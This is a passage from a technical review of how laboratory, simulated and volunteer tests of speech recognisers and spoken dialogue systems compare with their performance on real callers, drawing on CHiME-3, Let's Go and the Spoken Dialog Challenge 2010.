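Real calls would probably be harder to classify than these recordings, because Javadi and colleagues mixed the noise in by computer and left out speech that the model already transcribed badly when it was clean. Results on other kinds of data also suggest caution about tests that use artificial noise. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods of predicting accuracy without labels, using 29 datasets, mostly of images. The methods did well when the new data were artificially corrupted copies of the old,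 but generally failed when the data differed naturally.

**Agreement between recognisers** seems to be the most informative signal for estimating an actual WER. In *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics*, Waheed, Atwany and colleagues (2025) transcribed the same audio with a second, high-quality recogniser and calculated the first recogniser's WER as if the second transcript were correct. They also measured how closely the first transcript matched the audio in meaning. They then used a statistical model, fitted on public test sets with human transcripts, to estimate the WER from both measures.

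They tested 41 recognisers on four collections that were not used to fit the statistical model. The average gap between estimated and actual WER was 1.7 points on noisy audiobook readings, 3.1 on medical consultations, 6.5 on simulated air traffic control and 6.9 on accented parliamentary speech. One recogniser with an actual WER of 157.0% had an estimate of 59.3%, although the paper's abstract describes the gaps as single-digit throughout. The errors don't cancel out either, since all 41 estimates for the noisy audiobooks were too high.

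The estimates can also rank recognisers wrongly, which could lead a developer to choose a worse one. On the medical consultations, Whisper Large V3 had the lowest estimated WER, at 12.0%, but its actual WER was 18.7%. Thirteen other recognisers had lower actual WERs, the best of them 13.5%.

The second recogniser contributed most to the accuracy of the prediction. Without it, the average error in the predicted number of wrong words rose from 1.03 to 3.13, whereas dropping the comparison of meaning made almost no difference. Using five other recognisers instead of one reduced the error to 0.93. But adding recognisers will not reveal a mistake that they all make, such as the same misspelling of a local street name.

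Other methods have narrower uses. *Read What You Hear* (2026) scores a transcript by how well it accounts for the recorded sound. These scores can be used to rank several transcripts, but not to tell how many errors each contains. *ReFESS-QI* (2025) predicted WER for recordings in which software had separated overlapping speakers, with an average error of 14 to 17 points.

Agreement between recognisers may be most useful for deciding what people should transcribe. *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech* (2026) reports that when recognisers agreed on an utterance, the transcript was entirely correct more than 97% of the time, both in read speech and in dialogue. The bus line's developer could sort calls by whether two recognisers agree, transcribe a few of the calls where they agree and many of those where they disagree, and weight the two groups by their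 shares of traffic. The WER would then be calculated from human transcripts, with agreement used only to make the sampling more efficient.

### Accuracy on the line

Testing several systems may reveal a pattern that one system's score can't. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of more than 3,000 image classifiers on pictures like those they had trained on and on pictures from elsewhere. When the two accuracies were plotted against each other, the points lay almost exactly on a line for many pairs of datasets, so a model's accuracy on the familiar kind of picture predicted its accuracy on the other kind. The line explained 99.6% of the variation for 219 models on a remake of ImageNet, and 98.4% for 162 models on newer satellite pictures.

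The line is straight only after a transformation called the probit, written Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale, a rise from 98% to 99% is as large as a rise from 50% to 61%. The relation is

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found a = 0.768 and b = −0.287 for CIFAR-10.2, a remake of a popular set of small pictures. A classifier with 95% accuracy on the original pictures should therefore reach about 84% on the new ones.

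Fitting that line requires correct labels for the new data. Baek and colleagues found that neural networks often allow a way round this:

1. Run several models on the old test set and on the unlabelled new data.
2. For every pair of models, calculate how often they give the same answer on each set.
3. Fit a line to these agreement rates, again on the probit scale.
4. Apply the same a and b to each model's old accuracy.

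This works because the line for agreement usually has almost the same slope and intercept as the line for accuracy. On the eight datasets where the pattern held, the average error of the best version of the method was about 2 points or less, except on CIFAR-10.2, where it was 3.9 points. Where the pattern failed, the error was about 5 points. A developer can check for failure without labels by seeing whether the agreement rates lie on a line.

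These results come from older image classifiers, and exceptions were known from the start. Miller and colleagues found no reliable linear relationship between accuracy on breast tissue slides from the old hospitals and accuracy on slides from a new one. Models that scored 95% on the old hospitals' slides scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new ones. On wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models that were not. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even make the correlation negative. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) warns that agreement-based forecasts will be systematically too optimistic when models rely on misleading shortcuts in their training data.

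#### Tests on speech

Baranger and Maison (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models*, looked for a linear relationship between accuracy on clean and noisy recordings in 40 small models that recognise single spoken words. Accuracy on clean recordings explained 71% of the variation in accuracy on noisy ones among models trained on clean speech, and more than 87% among models trained on noisy speech. The relationship was weaker on recordings from other collections. It almost disappeared when the models used features from HuBERT, a large pretrained speech model, because they were then all about equally accurate.

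Full recognisers also fall into families with different lines. *OLMoASR* (2025) reports that its recognisers, trained on web audio, made more errors on LibriSpeech's audiobooks than recognisers trained on LibriSpeech, but far fewer on five other test sets. A line fitted to one family would forecast the other badly. Further training can have a similar effect. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026) describes a Turkish recogniser that reached the top of a public leaderboard after further training, but did worse than the unmodified Whisper Large V3 on the test sets its training data did not cover.

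Lin and colleagues fitted a line to their five audio-visual systems:

new WER = 10.4 × old WER + 8.1

A difference of 0.1 points on the old test, which is only 0.9 hours long, corresponds to a full point on the new one. The line predicts a WER of 18.0% for the system Auto-AVSR, but its actual WER was 14.0%, and it moved from third place on the old test to first on the new one. Its training data came from the same video source as the new test, which may explain its advantage.

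A fitted line therefore justifies a forecast only for systems similar to those used to fit it, under a similar shift. If the bus line's developer has test and field WER for eight earlier releases of one recogniser, they can reasonably use a line fitted to those results to forecast the ninth release's field WER on the same service. The fitted line provides little basis for forecasting the WER of a rival product with different training data, or of the ninth release once passengers can also call through a smart speaker.

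## Simulated recordings compared with real ones

Researchers can check whether scores on simulated recordings predict scores on real ones by recording people in noisy places and then simulating each recording. The classic example is CHiME-3, a 2015 public competition. Its speech recognisers are now obsolete, but its simulation failed mainly because of acoustics and human behaviour, which haven't changed.

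### How CHiME-3 paired its recordings

In *The third 'CHiME' Speech Separation and Recognition Challenge*, Barker, Marxer and colleagues (2015) describe the competition they organised. Twelve American talkers, six men and six women, read sentences from the Wall Street Journal off a tablet with six microphones in its frame. Each read about 100 sentences in a soundproofed booth and about 100 in each of four kinds of place: buses, cafés, pedestrian areas and busy streets. The tablet was typically about 40 cm away. The talkers also wore a headset microphone and repeated any sentence they misread. The signal-to-noise ratio at the tablet averaged about 5 dB.

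Four of the talkers supplied training data. Another four supplied the 1,640 real recordings of the development set, which teams used for tuning, and the last four supplied the 1,320 of the test set. Every real development and test recording had a simulated twin. Vincent, Watanabe and colleagues (2017) give the procedure in *An analysis of environment, microphone and data simulation mismatches*:

1. Use the headset signal to estimate the speech that reached each of the tablet's microphones.
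2. Subtract that speech from the real recording, which leaves the noise.
3. Track the talker's position relative to the tablet and calculate how long the direct sound takes to reach each microphone.
4. Take a booth recording of the same sentence and apply those changing delays to it.
5. Add the noise from step 2, at the SNR of the real recording.

This is the usual mixing method, with a simple delay in place of the room impulse response. Each simulated recording had the same words, noise, movement and SNR as the real one, but lacked echoes, differences between the microphones, occasional microphone faults, and any change in the voice caused by speaking in public. The organisers left out the echoes because nobody could estimate them reliably from such noisy recordings. Vincent and colleagues found the real and simulated speech quite similar on spectrograms, which plot the energy at each frequency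 over time.

### Error levels

The organisers supplied a baseline recogniser that used one of the six microphones. Its WER was:

| Place | Development, real | Development, simulated | Test, real | Test, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 23.5% | 14.6% | 51.8% | 20.6% |
| Café | 13.8% | 17.5% | 34.7% | 23.8% |
| Pedestrian area | 11.4% | 11.2% | 27.2% | 21.7% |
| Street | 15.8% | 13.9% | 20.1% | 19.9% |
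| All | 16.1% | 14.3% | 33.4% | 21.5% |

On the four talkers in the development set, the WER was less than two points lower on the simulated recordings than on the real ones. A second, simpler baseline had a WER of 18.7% on both. On the other four talkers, the WER was 12 points lower on recordings simulated by the same procedure than on real ones. Anyone who had checked only the development set would have thought the simulation excellent.

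Vincent and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the test talkers, whose speech was less intelligible in noisy places than in the booth. The development talkers were about equally intelligible in both. Barker and colleagues found that three of the four test talkers had particularly challenging speaking styles. Error rates were higher for the test talkers even on the headset microphone, which also suggests that the voices mattered more than the surroundings.

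The gap also varied by place. On the test set, it was 31 points on buses and 0.2 points on the street, and buses accounted for about two thirds of the total gap. In both sets, buses were the hardest of the four places in the real recordings but easier than cafés in the simulated ones, which would seriously mislead a bus line relying on the simulation.

Barker and colleagues suggest two reasons why buses were so hard. Vibration made the tablet difficult to hold steady, and people spoke quietly so that other passengers wouldn't overhear or be disturbed. In a longer analysis, *The Third 'CHIME' Speech Separation and Recognition Challenge*, Barker, Marxer and colleagues (2016) add a third possibility, echoes from the hard surfaces of a small space.

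The longer analysis also comes closer than anything else in CHiME-3 to measuring Lombard speech. After weighting the sound for perceived loudness, the researchers found that buses were clearly the quietest of the four places, but that the weighted SNR differed much less between places than the noise did. The talkers had probably raised their voices beside the road and lowered them on the bus. The headset may also have picked up background noise, which would make the SNR in loud places look better than it was, and the researchers couldn't separate the two explanations.

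Recording volunteers while they hear bus noise through headphones may not capture how people speak on a bus. In a laboratory they will probably speak up, but on a real bus, with a stranger in the next seat, they may lower their voices. A developer who uses this method should also record at least a few people on real buses.

The gap between real and simulated speech evidently depends on the recogniser as well as the talkers' voices, because a better system almost eliminated it. The strongest baseline for the follow-up competition, CHiME-4, combined five microphones and used a better language model. Its WER on the same test talkers was 11.5% on real speech and 10.9% on simulated speech.

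### The beamforming failure

Vincent and colleagues argue that the absolute error rate matters less than whether an improvement on simulated speech carries over to real speech. Most improvements did, but the main exception was a form of beamforming, which combines signals from several microphones to favour sound from one direction.

The simplest method, delay-and-sum, shifts the microphone signals so that the talker's voice lines up and then averages them. The voice adds up fully, while noise from elsewhere partly cancels. Minimum variance distortionless response (MVDR) beamforming is more ambitious. At each frequency it picks a weight w for each microphone so that as little noise as possible remains, on condition that the voice passes through unchanged:

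minimise the noise power in the output, subject to w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … = 1

Here d₁, d₂ and so on describe how sound from the talker's direction should reach each microphone, and how well the method works depends on how accurate that description is.

A two-microphone example at a single frequency, with invented numbers and no delays, shows how a reflection can make MVDR remove part of the voice. The MVDR weights are calculated as if the voice reached both microphones with strength 1. A noise reaches the first microphone with strength 1 and the second with strength 0.8. Weights of −4 and 5 keep the voice at −4 + 5 = 1 and remove the noise, because −4 + 5 × 0.8 = 0. If a reflection off the table reduces the voice to 0.9 at the second microphone, the voice's amplitude in the output falls by half, to −4 + 5 × 0.9 = 0.5. Delay-and-sum, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, would keep 95% of the voice but also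 90% of this noise.

In the CHiME-3 simulation, the voice reached each microphone by the direct path alone, exactly as MVDR assumes. On real recordings, reflections changed the voice's apparent direction at each frequency, and the beamformer cancelled part of it. The CHiME-3 version had a safeguard against extreme weights, called diagonal loading, and still failed. These are WERs on the development set with the simpler baseline recogniser, retrained for each method:

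| Method | Real | Simulated | Reduction, real | Reduction, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One microphone | 18.7% | 18.7% | | |
| MVDR | 18.2% | 10.8% | 3% | 42% |
| Delay-and-sum | 12.4% | 14.5% | 34% | 22% |
| Multichannel alignment | 10.7% | 12.5% | 43% | 33% |

MVDR was the best of these methods on simulated speech and the worst on real speech. The organisers' own version did even more harm on the test set. It cut the simulated WER from 21.6% to 10.6%, so a developer with only simulated recordings would have expected it to halve the errors, but it raised the real WER from 33.2% to 37.4%.

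Multichannel alignment avoids the problem by estimating from the recording itself how the voice at each microphone relates to the others, reflections included. Mask-based methods do something similar by estimating which parts of the sound, at each moment and frequency, are mostly speech and which are mostly noise, then calculating the weights from those parts. The competition's winner used a mask-based version of MVDR, which performed similarly on real and simulated speech. The fault therefore lay in assuming a single clean direction, which MVDR can work well without.

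Another team's mask-based beamformer cut the simpler baseline's test-set WER by 56% on real speech and 55% on simulated speech, even though simulated WER for the same talkers was 12 points too low. Changes to the recogniser also produced fairly similar gains on real and simulated speech. Replacing a basic neural network with the winner's more elaborate design cut test WER by 20% on real speech and 23% on simulated speech.

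The missing echoes in simulated recordings could also lead a team to discard software that helps on real ones. Several teams used software that removes reverberation. It helped on real recordings, but made less difference or even did harm on simulated ones, because they had no reverberation to remove.

### Choosing between the entries

Barker and colleagues report both real and simulated test scores for 25 entries and the baseline. The correlation works out at 0.71, and the same entry won on both kinds of speech. However, much of that correlation comes from separating good systems from poor ones. Fifteen entries had simulated WERs between 6% and 10%, and among those the organisers found no significant correlation with real WER. (It works out at −0.24.)

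The entry that ranked second on simulated speech, with a word error rate (WER) of 6.1%, tied for fifteenth on real speech, with 14.3%. Another entry ranked second on real speech, with 9.1%, but tied for twelfth on simulated speech. The worst prediction was for an entry with a WER of 6.9% on simulated speech and 23.1% on real speech. No single correction factor would have helped, because real WER was 3.3 times simulated WER for that entry and 0.8 times for another.

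The teams knew that only the real recordings counted towards the ranking, so they presumably tuned their systems for real speech. The organisers say it is unclear whether the results would have been the same if the teams had tuned for simulated speech. The relationship between simulated and real results might well have been weaker, since MVDR shows how much a system can gain from the lack of echoes in simulated recordings.

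### Real recordings of other people

The development set was well matched to the real test set. Both were recorded with the same tablet and procedure in the same four kinds of place, but the talkers and the particular buses and cafés were different. According to the longer analysis by Barker and colleagues, test WERs were typically double the development WERs. The winner's WER rose from 3.5% to 5.8%. Another entry went from 5.5% to 18.6% and dropped from third place to eighteenth, while one that started at 5.6% rose to only 11.3% and came fourth.

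The analysis gives several likely causes. One test talker spoke much faster than the others, the SNR was generally lower, and the microphones had developed more faults by the time the organisers recorded the test set. With only four talkers in each set, one unusual talker affects a quarter of the data. Leaving out recordings with signs of microphone trouble reduced the winner's test WER from 5.8% to 4.7%.

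Real development recordings, made with other people on other buses, still predicted the systems' relative performance better than simulated copies of the test recordings did. Across the baseline and the 24 entries with a development score, the correlation with real test WER was 0.94 for development WER and 0.72 for simulated test WER. The development recordings were much less useful for choosing among the leaders, since the correlation was only 0.46 for the 17 entries with development WERs under 9%.

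### Similarity and intelligibility measures

A developer might hope to judge a match without transcribing anything, by measuring how alike two sets of noise are. Vincent and colleagues tried this with the CHiME-3 background recordings. They fitted a statistical model to eight minutes of noise from one recording, r, and calculated how well it described later noise from another, r′:

LLR = log P(noise from r′ | model of r) − log P(noise from r | model of r)

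A log-likelihood ratio (LLR) near zero means that a model of one noise fits another noise about as well as the one it was built from, and a large negative value means that it fits poorly. The result depends on which noise is modelled. A model of café noise fitted street noise well (0.2), but a model of street noise fitted café noise badly (−10.0).

The researchers then trained recognisers on speech from one kind of place at a time and tested them on all four. By the LLR, noise from other buses was the best match for bus noise. But the recogniser trained on buses had the highest WER on buses, 45.6%, and the one trained on streets had the lowest, 40.3%. Overall, Vincent and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between the LLR and WER. The experiment was about choosing training noise, so it doesn't show whether the LLR could help in choosing test noise. Still, test noise with a good similarity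 score may not predict field performance well.

Measures of intelligibility have done better, at least on simulated speech. Short-time objective intelligibility (STOI) compares a degraded recording with a clean one by correlating the rise and fall of their loudness in 15 frequency bands. In *Speech enhancement for robust automatic speech recognition*, Moore, Peso Parada and Naylor (2017) applied six ways of cleaning up speech to recordings in 54 conditions, which varied in room, distance, type of noise and SNR. They then ran an improved version of the CHiME-3 baseline recogniser on the processed recordings.

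The relative improvement in STOI correlated with the relative reduction in WER at 0.79, compared with 0.55 for PESQ, a measure of perceived speech quality, and 0.46 for a measure of reverberation. STOI therefore accounted for about 62% of the variation in WER reduction, which would make it useful for choosing which methods to test fully. But Moore and colleagues simulated all their test speech using measured room responses, and did not check whether the relationship held for people speaking live in the same rooms.

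On real CHiME-3 speech, Barker and colleagues found much weaker correlations between STOI and the WER of single utterances. The strongest was −0.30, for the average over all systems on the test set (negative because more intelligible speech leads to fewer errors). For the winning system it was −0.12, no better than plain SNR. These figures aren't directly comparable with 0.79, because Moore and colleagues scored whole conditions of 330 sentences each, which averages out most of the chance variation, and their SNRs ranged from 0 to 20 dB. They also had the exact clean speech that STOI requires, whereas the researchers using CHiME-3 had to estimate it from the headset. The bus line's developer would have no clean version of a real call.

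### A closer simulation in a quiet flat

CHiME-3 combined loud noise with a simulation that had no echoes. In *Realistic multi-microphone data simulation for distant speech recognition* (Ravanelli, Svaizer and Omologo, 2016), the main difficulty was instead reverberation, with an RT60 of about 0.75 seconds. Four Americans read 272 sentences in the living room of a flat with microphones on its walls and ceiling, then read the same sentences in a studio. To simulate the living-room recordings, the researchers measured a room impulse response for each position and direction in which someone had spoken and applied it to the studio speech.

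The simulation worked well, producing word error rates (WER) close to those on real recordings. With the best recogniser and one ceiling microphone, WER was 12.0% on real speech and 13.2% on simulated speech. Delay-and-sum beamforming over six microphones reduced these to 10.7% and 11.6%, nearly the same proportional gain. Across all six recognisers, real and simulated WER on the single microphone differed by an average of about 6% in relative terms. Some of that difference is unavoidable because nobody says a sentence exactly the same way twice.

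When the researchers calculated the impulse responses with the image-source method instead of measuring them, the best recogniser's WER on simulated speech was 15.3%, about three points too high. The calculation used the room's dimensions, its reverberation time and a talker facing a particular direction, but it treated the room as an empty box.

This experiment was an easier test of simulation than CHiME-3. The talkers had little noise to speak over and no strangers listening, so they had less reason to change their voices. The six recognisers' single-microphone WERs also ranged from 12.0% to 62.2%, and almost any reasonable test would rank such different systems correctly. Ravanelli and colleagues didn't try MVDR, so their results don't show whether measured responses would have prevented its failure.

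### Current recognisers

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 suggest that part of the old pattern still holds. Tests on simulated speech usually rank very different recognisers in roughly the right order, but the error rates can be far from those on real recordings, and small flaws in the simulation affect some systems much more than others.

The most favourable evidence is the office test by Saini and colleagues, which compared measured and simulated room responses. Among the 15 leading models, the difference between the two WERs ranged from −2.5 to +2.8 points. The paper gives no correlation, but its standard deviations (6.7 points for measured responses, 6.9 for simulated ones and 1.2 for the difference) imply one:

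r = (6.7² + 6.9² − 1.2²) / (2 × 6.7 × 6.9) ≈ 0.98

This is far higher than the 0.71 in CHiME-3, but the test was much narrower. Only the echoes differed between the two versions, whereas in CHiME-3 the test talkers' voices changed too. All the models use a single microphone, so the test can't reveal a failure like MVDR's. Phones and smart speakers often combine signals from several microphones before recognition, and developers of devices that do so should still check any gain from beamforming on real recordings.

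Tuncer and colleagues made larger changes by replacing the speakers with synthetic voices. They ranked 19 recognisers on synthetic and real speech, and the two rankings agreed fairly well. Roughly 4 to 19 of the 171 pairs of recognisers changed order, depending on the synthesiser and the processing. But the recognisers ranged from the smallest Whisper model to recent large models, so many of the pairs were easy to rank.

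They also tried to correct the WER level by giving each synthetic recording the frequency balance, background noise, loudness and compression of its real counterpart. With a stock voice from the synthesiser XTTS-v2, which was too easy to recognise, this cut the average error in WER from 5.8 points to 1.9. The set became as useful for estimating real WER as 45 random real recordings, up from 9. With Chatterbox's stock voice, which already gave close to the right WER, the same processing increased the error from 2.7 points to 5.1.

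The best combination was a Chatterbox imitation of each speaker with the real recording's sound added. It was worth 122 real recordings with six recognisers (interval 49 to 239) and 70 with all 19. Adding another realistic feature didn't always help. When the researchers also matched XTTS-v2's speaking rate to the real speaker's, the WER on its speech rose to 13.5 points above the WER on real recordings, perhaps because the synthesiser controls speed badly.

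Ordinary noise from a sound library could also bring the error level close to that of real recordings. For Piper, another synthesiser whose speech was too easy to recognise, adding noise or reverberation made the test set worth 31 to 39 real recordings, up from 4. But agreement with real speech about which sentences were hard fell from 0.48 to about 0.40. A developer who adds noise until the average WER looks right may therefore still be getting errors in the wrong sentences.

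## Laboratory tests compared with service to real callers and users

The talkers in CHiME-3 read sentences to a tablet that did not reply, whereas callers to a telephone service get replies, some of them wrong, that affect what they say next. To find out whether a test predicts performance in that kind of service, researchers have to test a system on volunteers and then open it to the public. Most of the studies described here that did so date from 1990 to 2010. Their recognisers are obsolete, but the differences between callers and volunteers still matter to anyone testing a voice agent.

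### City names on the telephone

Chigier and Spitz had two sets of recordings of the same 15 city names. Volunteers had read one set over the telephone, and the other came from real callers to a directory enquiries line. They trained one copy of a recogniser on each set and tested both copies on fresh recordings of both kinds. Spitz gives the accuracies:

| Training speech | Tested on volunteers | Tested on real callers |
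|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 95.9% | 52.0% |
| Real callers | 91.1% | 87.7% |

A developer who trained and tested on volunteers, as was then normal, would have expected about 4 errors in 100 answers but got 48 with real callers. The laboratory test also ranked the copies in the wrong order. The copy trained on volunteers was 4.8 points ahead on volunteers but 35.7 points behind on real callers.

For the copy of the recogniser trained on real callers, the laboratory test overestimated field accuracy by only 3.4 points. Chigier and Spitz concluded that either laboratory speech or real callers' speech can accurately test a system trained this way. The same laboratory recordings therefore predicted field accuracy well for one copy and very poorly for another, and the developer could not have told from the laboratory scores which prediction was accurate.

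To find the cause, Spitz's group replaced parts of the volunteer-trained recogniser, one at a time, with parts trained on real callers. Replacing only its model of silence raised accuracy on real callers from 52% to 82%. The two sets of recordings differed in how long people paused before they spoke and how much those pauses varied, while background sound and SNR were much the same. The volunteers knew they had limited time before the next prompt, and the researchers had trimmed the recordings by hand. Mixing telephone noise into the volunteers' recordings would not have corrected this difference.

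Most of the remaining roughly 6 points came from the models of speech sounds. Even the copy trained on real callers was 8 points less accurate on their speech than the volunteer-trained copy was on volunteers' speech. Spitz took this to mean that real callers' speech is inherently harder to recognise.

The figure of 87.7% still overstates how well the service would perform, because the experiment used only answers that consisted of a city name and nothing else. In the trial of four prompts, the share of such answers ranged from 15% to 64%, depending on the wording of the question. If the recogniser got 87.7% of those right and failed on everything else, it would handle 13% of calls with the worst wording and 56% with the best. No plausible improvement in the recogniser's acoustic models would have helped as much as the better wording. Between 14% and 23% of callers said nothing in response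 to the automated questions.

Another of the NYNEX trials suggests that recordings of callers talking to human operators are not the best available match for a service that is about to be automated. Operators asked callers whether they wanted the company to dial the number for an extra charge. Among callers who accepted, a plain "yes" works out at 9% of answers to an operator, 48% when a machine played a recording of the same question, and 85% when the recording explicitly asked for "yes" or "no". People simplified their speech as soon as they noticed the machine, so a test set of operator calls would have made the automated service look much harder to build than it was.

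### Closing the gap after launch

*Ten case studies of the effect of field conditions on speech recognition errors*, by Thomson of Lucent (1997), followed ten telephone services from the laboratory through their first deployment and several rounds of changes in the field. Across the services, accuracy fell when real customers used the systems, but it could recover to the laboratory level with careful data collection and enough time for updates.

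If that holds generally, a laboratory score predicts what a service can eventually achieve better than it predicts performance in the first month. That reading is generous, though, because the owners of the ten services thought them worth several rounds of improvement, and the services may have been easier to fix than most.

*Let's go public! taking a spoken dialog system to the real world* (Raux, Langner and colleagues, 2005) reports higher error rates with public callers than in more controlled conditions. Carnegie Mellon University opened its research system, Let's Go, to the public in March 2005. It answered calls to a Pittsburgh bus line at night and at weekends, when the transport authority's operators had gone home. In the first three weeks its word error rate was 68%, or 60% excluding turns without speech meant for the system. In more controlled conditions, the word error rate with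 the same recognition engine and acoustic models had been 17% for native speakers and 43% for non-native speakers.

*Doing Research on a Deployed Spoken Dialogue System* (Raux, Bohus and colleagues, 2006) reports that retraining the acoustic models on the new calls improved word error rate only marginally on held-out calls. The researchers suspected that their models were too simple for the task. NYNEX's recogniser had gained 36 points from similar retraining, but it only had to choose between 15 names, and most of its problems came from one badly trained part.

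### Volunteers and real callers on one system

Let's Go gave researchers a rare chance to compare volunteers with the public on the same version of one system. Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007), in *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, surveyed 15 studies to find out how researchers usually run such tests. Following that practice, they brought 39 people from the University of Pittsburgh into a laboratory, gave them a landline telephone and asked them to complete three set tasks. They compared 102 of the volunteers' calls with 200 calls from the public.

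Task completion, as estimated from the system's logs, was 80.7% for the volunteers and 67% for the public. The volunteers did better even though one of their three tasks required a change of buses, which the system couldn't plan.

Volunteers also used more words per turn, spoke faster and took more turns per call than real callers, who interrupted more, asked for help more and used the keypad more. Most real callers opened with a route number because they already knew which bus they wanted, while volunteers often opened with a place, perhaps because the tasks gave them places. The researchers transcribed the opening utterances by hand and found that 20% of those from real callers contained only background noise, compared with 2% of those from volunteers.

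The recogniser's average confidence and the share of turns it rejected did not differ significantly between the groups, so a developer who watched only those two numbers after launch would have seen no sign of this. Ai and colleagues warn that both figures come from the recogniser itself and don't prove that it worked equally well in both places.

The conversations had a similar overall structure, in that callers in both groups gave information at similar rates. Volunteers may therefore be good enough for testing whether the system asks its questions in a sensible order, but they are poor predictors of interruptions, silence or noise.

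Turunen, Hakulinen and Kainulainen (2006), in *Evaluation of a spoken dialogue system with usability tests and long-term pilot studies*, made a similar comparison for another bus timetable service, with 30 months of real use. Help requests, interruptions and silences all differed significantly between the usability tests and real use. The largest difference was in explicit requests to quit, at 65% in the usability tests and 3% in real use. Presumably the volunteers told the system they had finished out of politeness, while real callers just hung up.

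### The Spoken Dialog Challenge

*Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010* is the most useful of the older studies because it tried several systems in both a controlled test and public service, so it can show whether the test ranked them correctly. Black, Burger and colleagues gave research teams the software and past calls of Let's Go, a bus-information system, and invited them to build their own. Four systems entered the controlled test.

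The callers in that test were mainly speech researchers from around the world. A web page showed each of them eight tasks, mostly as pictures to avoid suggesting wording, and they called each system twice. Most knew little of Pittsburgh's geography. The organisers dropped system 2, a student's class project with connection faults, and let the other three answer the public's calls in July and August 2010. People then judged from the logs whether each call had produced a correct answer. Standard errors are in brackets, in percentage points.

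| | System 1 | System 3 | System 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion, controlled test | 64.9% (5.0) | 89.4% (3.6) | 74.6% (4.8) |
| Task completion, public | 60.3% (1.9) | 64.6% (2.3) | 71.9% (1.7) |
| WER, controlled test | 38.4% | 27.9% | 27.5% |
| WER, public | 43.8% | 42.5% | 35.7% |
| Words per turn, controlled test | 2.87 | 2.73 | 2.25 |
| Words per turn, public | 2.15 | 2.22 | 1.63 |

System 3 came first in the controlled test, almost 15 points ahead of system 4, but second with the public, 7 points behind system 4. The other two pairs of systems kept their order. Chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. If the calls are treated as independent, the 95% interval is about 3 to 27 points for system 3's lead in the test and about 2 to 13 points for system 4's lead with the public. The true intervals are somewhat wider because the same people called more than once.

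Laboratory scores were on average 10.7 points higher than scores in service, but subtracting 10.7 from each laboratory score would not have given useful predictions, because the drop varied widely between systems. System 3 dropped 24.8 points, while systems 1 and 4 dropped 4.6 and 2.7 points, which could be chance.

For system 1 the forecast of the total looks respectable, yet the test was badly wrong about how calls would fail. The published breakdown of outcomes implies these shares of all calls, with the controlled test first and the public second:

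| Kind of failure | System 1 | System 3 | System 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer by the end of the call | 3% → 19% | 1% → 14% | 10% → 11% |
| Wrongly told there was no such bus, or that the route wasn't covered | 6% → 14% | 0% → 18% | 0% → 11% |
| Wrong bus times | 26% → 7% | 9% → 3% | 16% → 6% |

When researchers called systems 1 and 4, the most common failure was a wrong bus time. The public rarely got wrong times, but often got no answer or a mistaken refusal. Researchers who didn't know Pittsburgh may not have noticed when a system misheard the name of a stop, whereas a resident would have corrected it or hung up. Some of the public's calls also ended without an answer because the bus arrived, and the organisers counted those as failures. A developer who used the controlled test to decide what to fix would have worked on wrong times instead of the failures the public met more often.

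#### Why the winner fell behind

Black and colleagues trace most of the change to recognition errors. Calls with a higher WER were less likely to succeed, and this relationship was very similar across all three systems. Systems 3 and 4 had almost the same WER when the researchers called, but system 3's was 6.8 points higher than system 4's when the public did.

The organisers suggest that the design of the conversation caused this difference. System 4 always asked for one piece of information at a time. System 3 gave callers more freedom and was the least likely to confirm what it had heard, which made its calls the shortest. Speech researchers may answer sensibly however a machine phrases its questions, while the public needs more guidance. The organisers consider this explanation probable but did not test it, for example by giving system 3 the questions from system 4.

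The three systems in public use allow a rough estimate of how much system 3 might have gained from better acoustics. Across them, each extra point of WER went with about 1.3 points less task completion. System 3's WER rose by 14.6 points, which would account for about 19 of the 25 points of task completion it lost. System 4 served the same public, and its WER rose by 8.2 points. If street noise, poor lines and hurried callers would raise any system's WER by that much, they account for about 11 of system 3's lost points. Its additional recognition errors would account for another 8, and something other than WER for the last 6. A slope drawn through three systems is very uncertain, so this split only suggests that noise was probably less than half the problem.

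Three systems are also too few to estimate how often a controlled test ranks the wrong system first. The test and the public service differed in callers, telephones, surroundings and reasons for calling, all at once. One system ran in Europe over a less reliable connection, and the organisers suspect that telephone faults kept some calls from reaching system 3. If those faults also degraded the audio of calls that got through, they could explain part of its higher WER.

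The systems also took turns answering calls, each for two days at a time and 14 days in total, with an equal share of weekdays and weekends. People who called twice in one day therefore reached the same system, but the systems were compared on different days. Randomly assigning each call would have made the comparison cleaner, but it would have confused anyone who called back.

#### Inside the system that won

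AT&T built the system that won the live test. In *An Empirical Evaluation of a Statistical Dialog System in Public Use*, Williams examined whether the system's main new technique had helped. For each piece of information, the system kept a list of possible answers with a probability for each and updated the probabilities whenever the caller spoke, whereas a conventional system keeps only the recogniser's best guess. Earlier laboratory studies had found that the method made systems more robust to recognition errors.

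| Information | Answers scored | Best guess correct | With tracked probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | 1,520 | 50.6% | 52.6% |
| Stop | 2,235 | 59.3% | 55.7% |
| Date | 173 | 71.7% | 80.3% |
| Time | 157 | 51.0% | 40.1% |

Out of 4,085 answers in total, the method got 52 fewer right than the simple best guess. The system therefore seems to have won despite its novelty, which makes the organisers' emphasis on dialogue design more believable.

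One cause was programming errors that distorted some of the probabilities. Another was that the starting probability for each place depended on how many stops it had, so "downtown", with 17 stops, began more than 20 times as likely as the airport, with one, even though many callers wanted the airport. The team had records of past calls but deliberately did not use them, to see whether it could do without them. A test set that contained each destination equally often, or in proportion to its stops, would have hidden the mistake.

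### Noise and everything else

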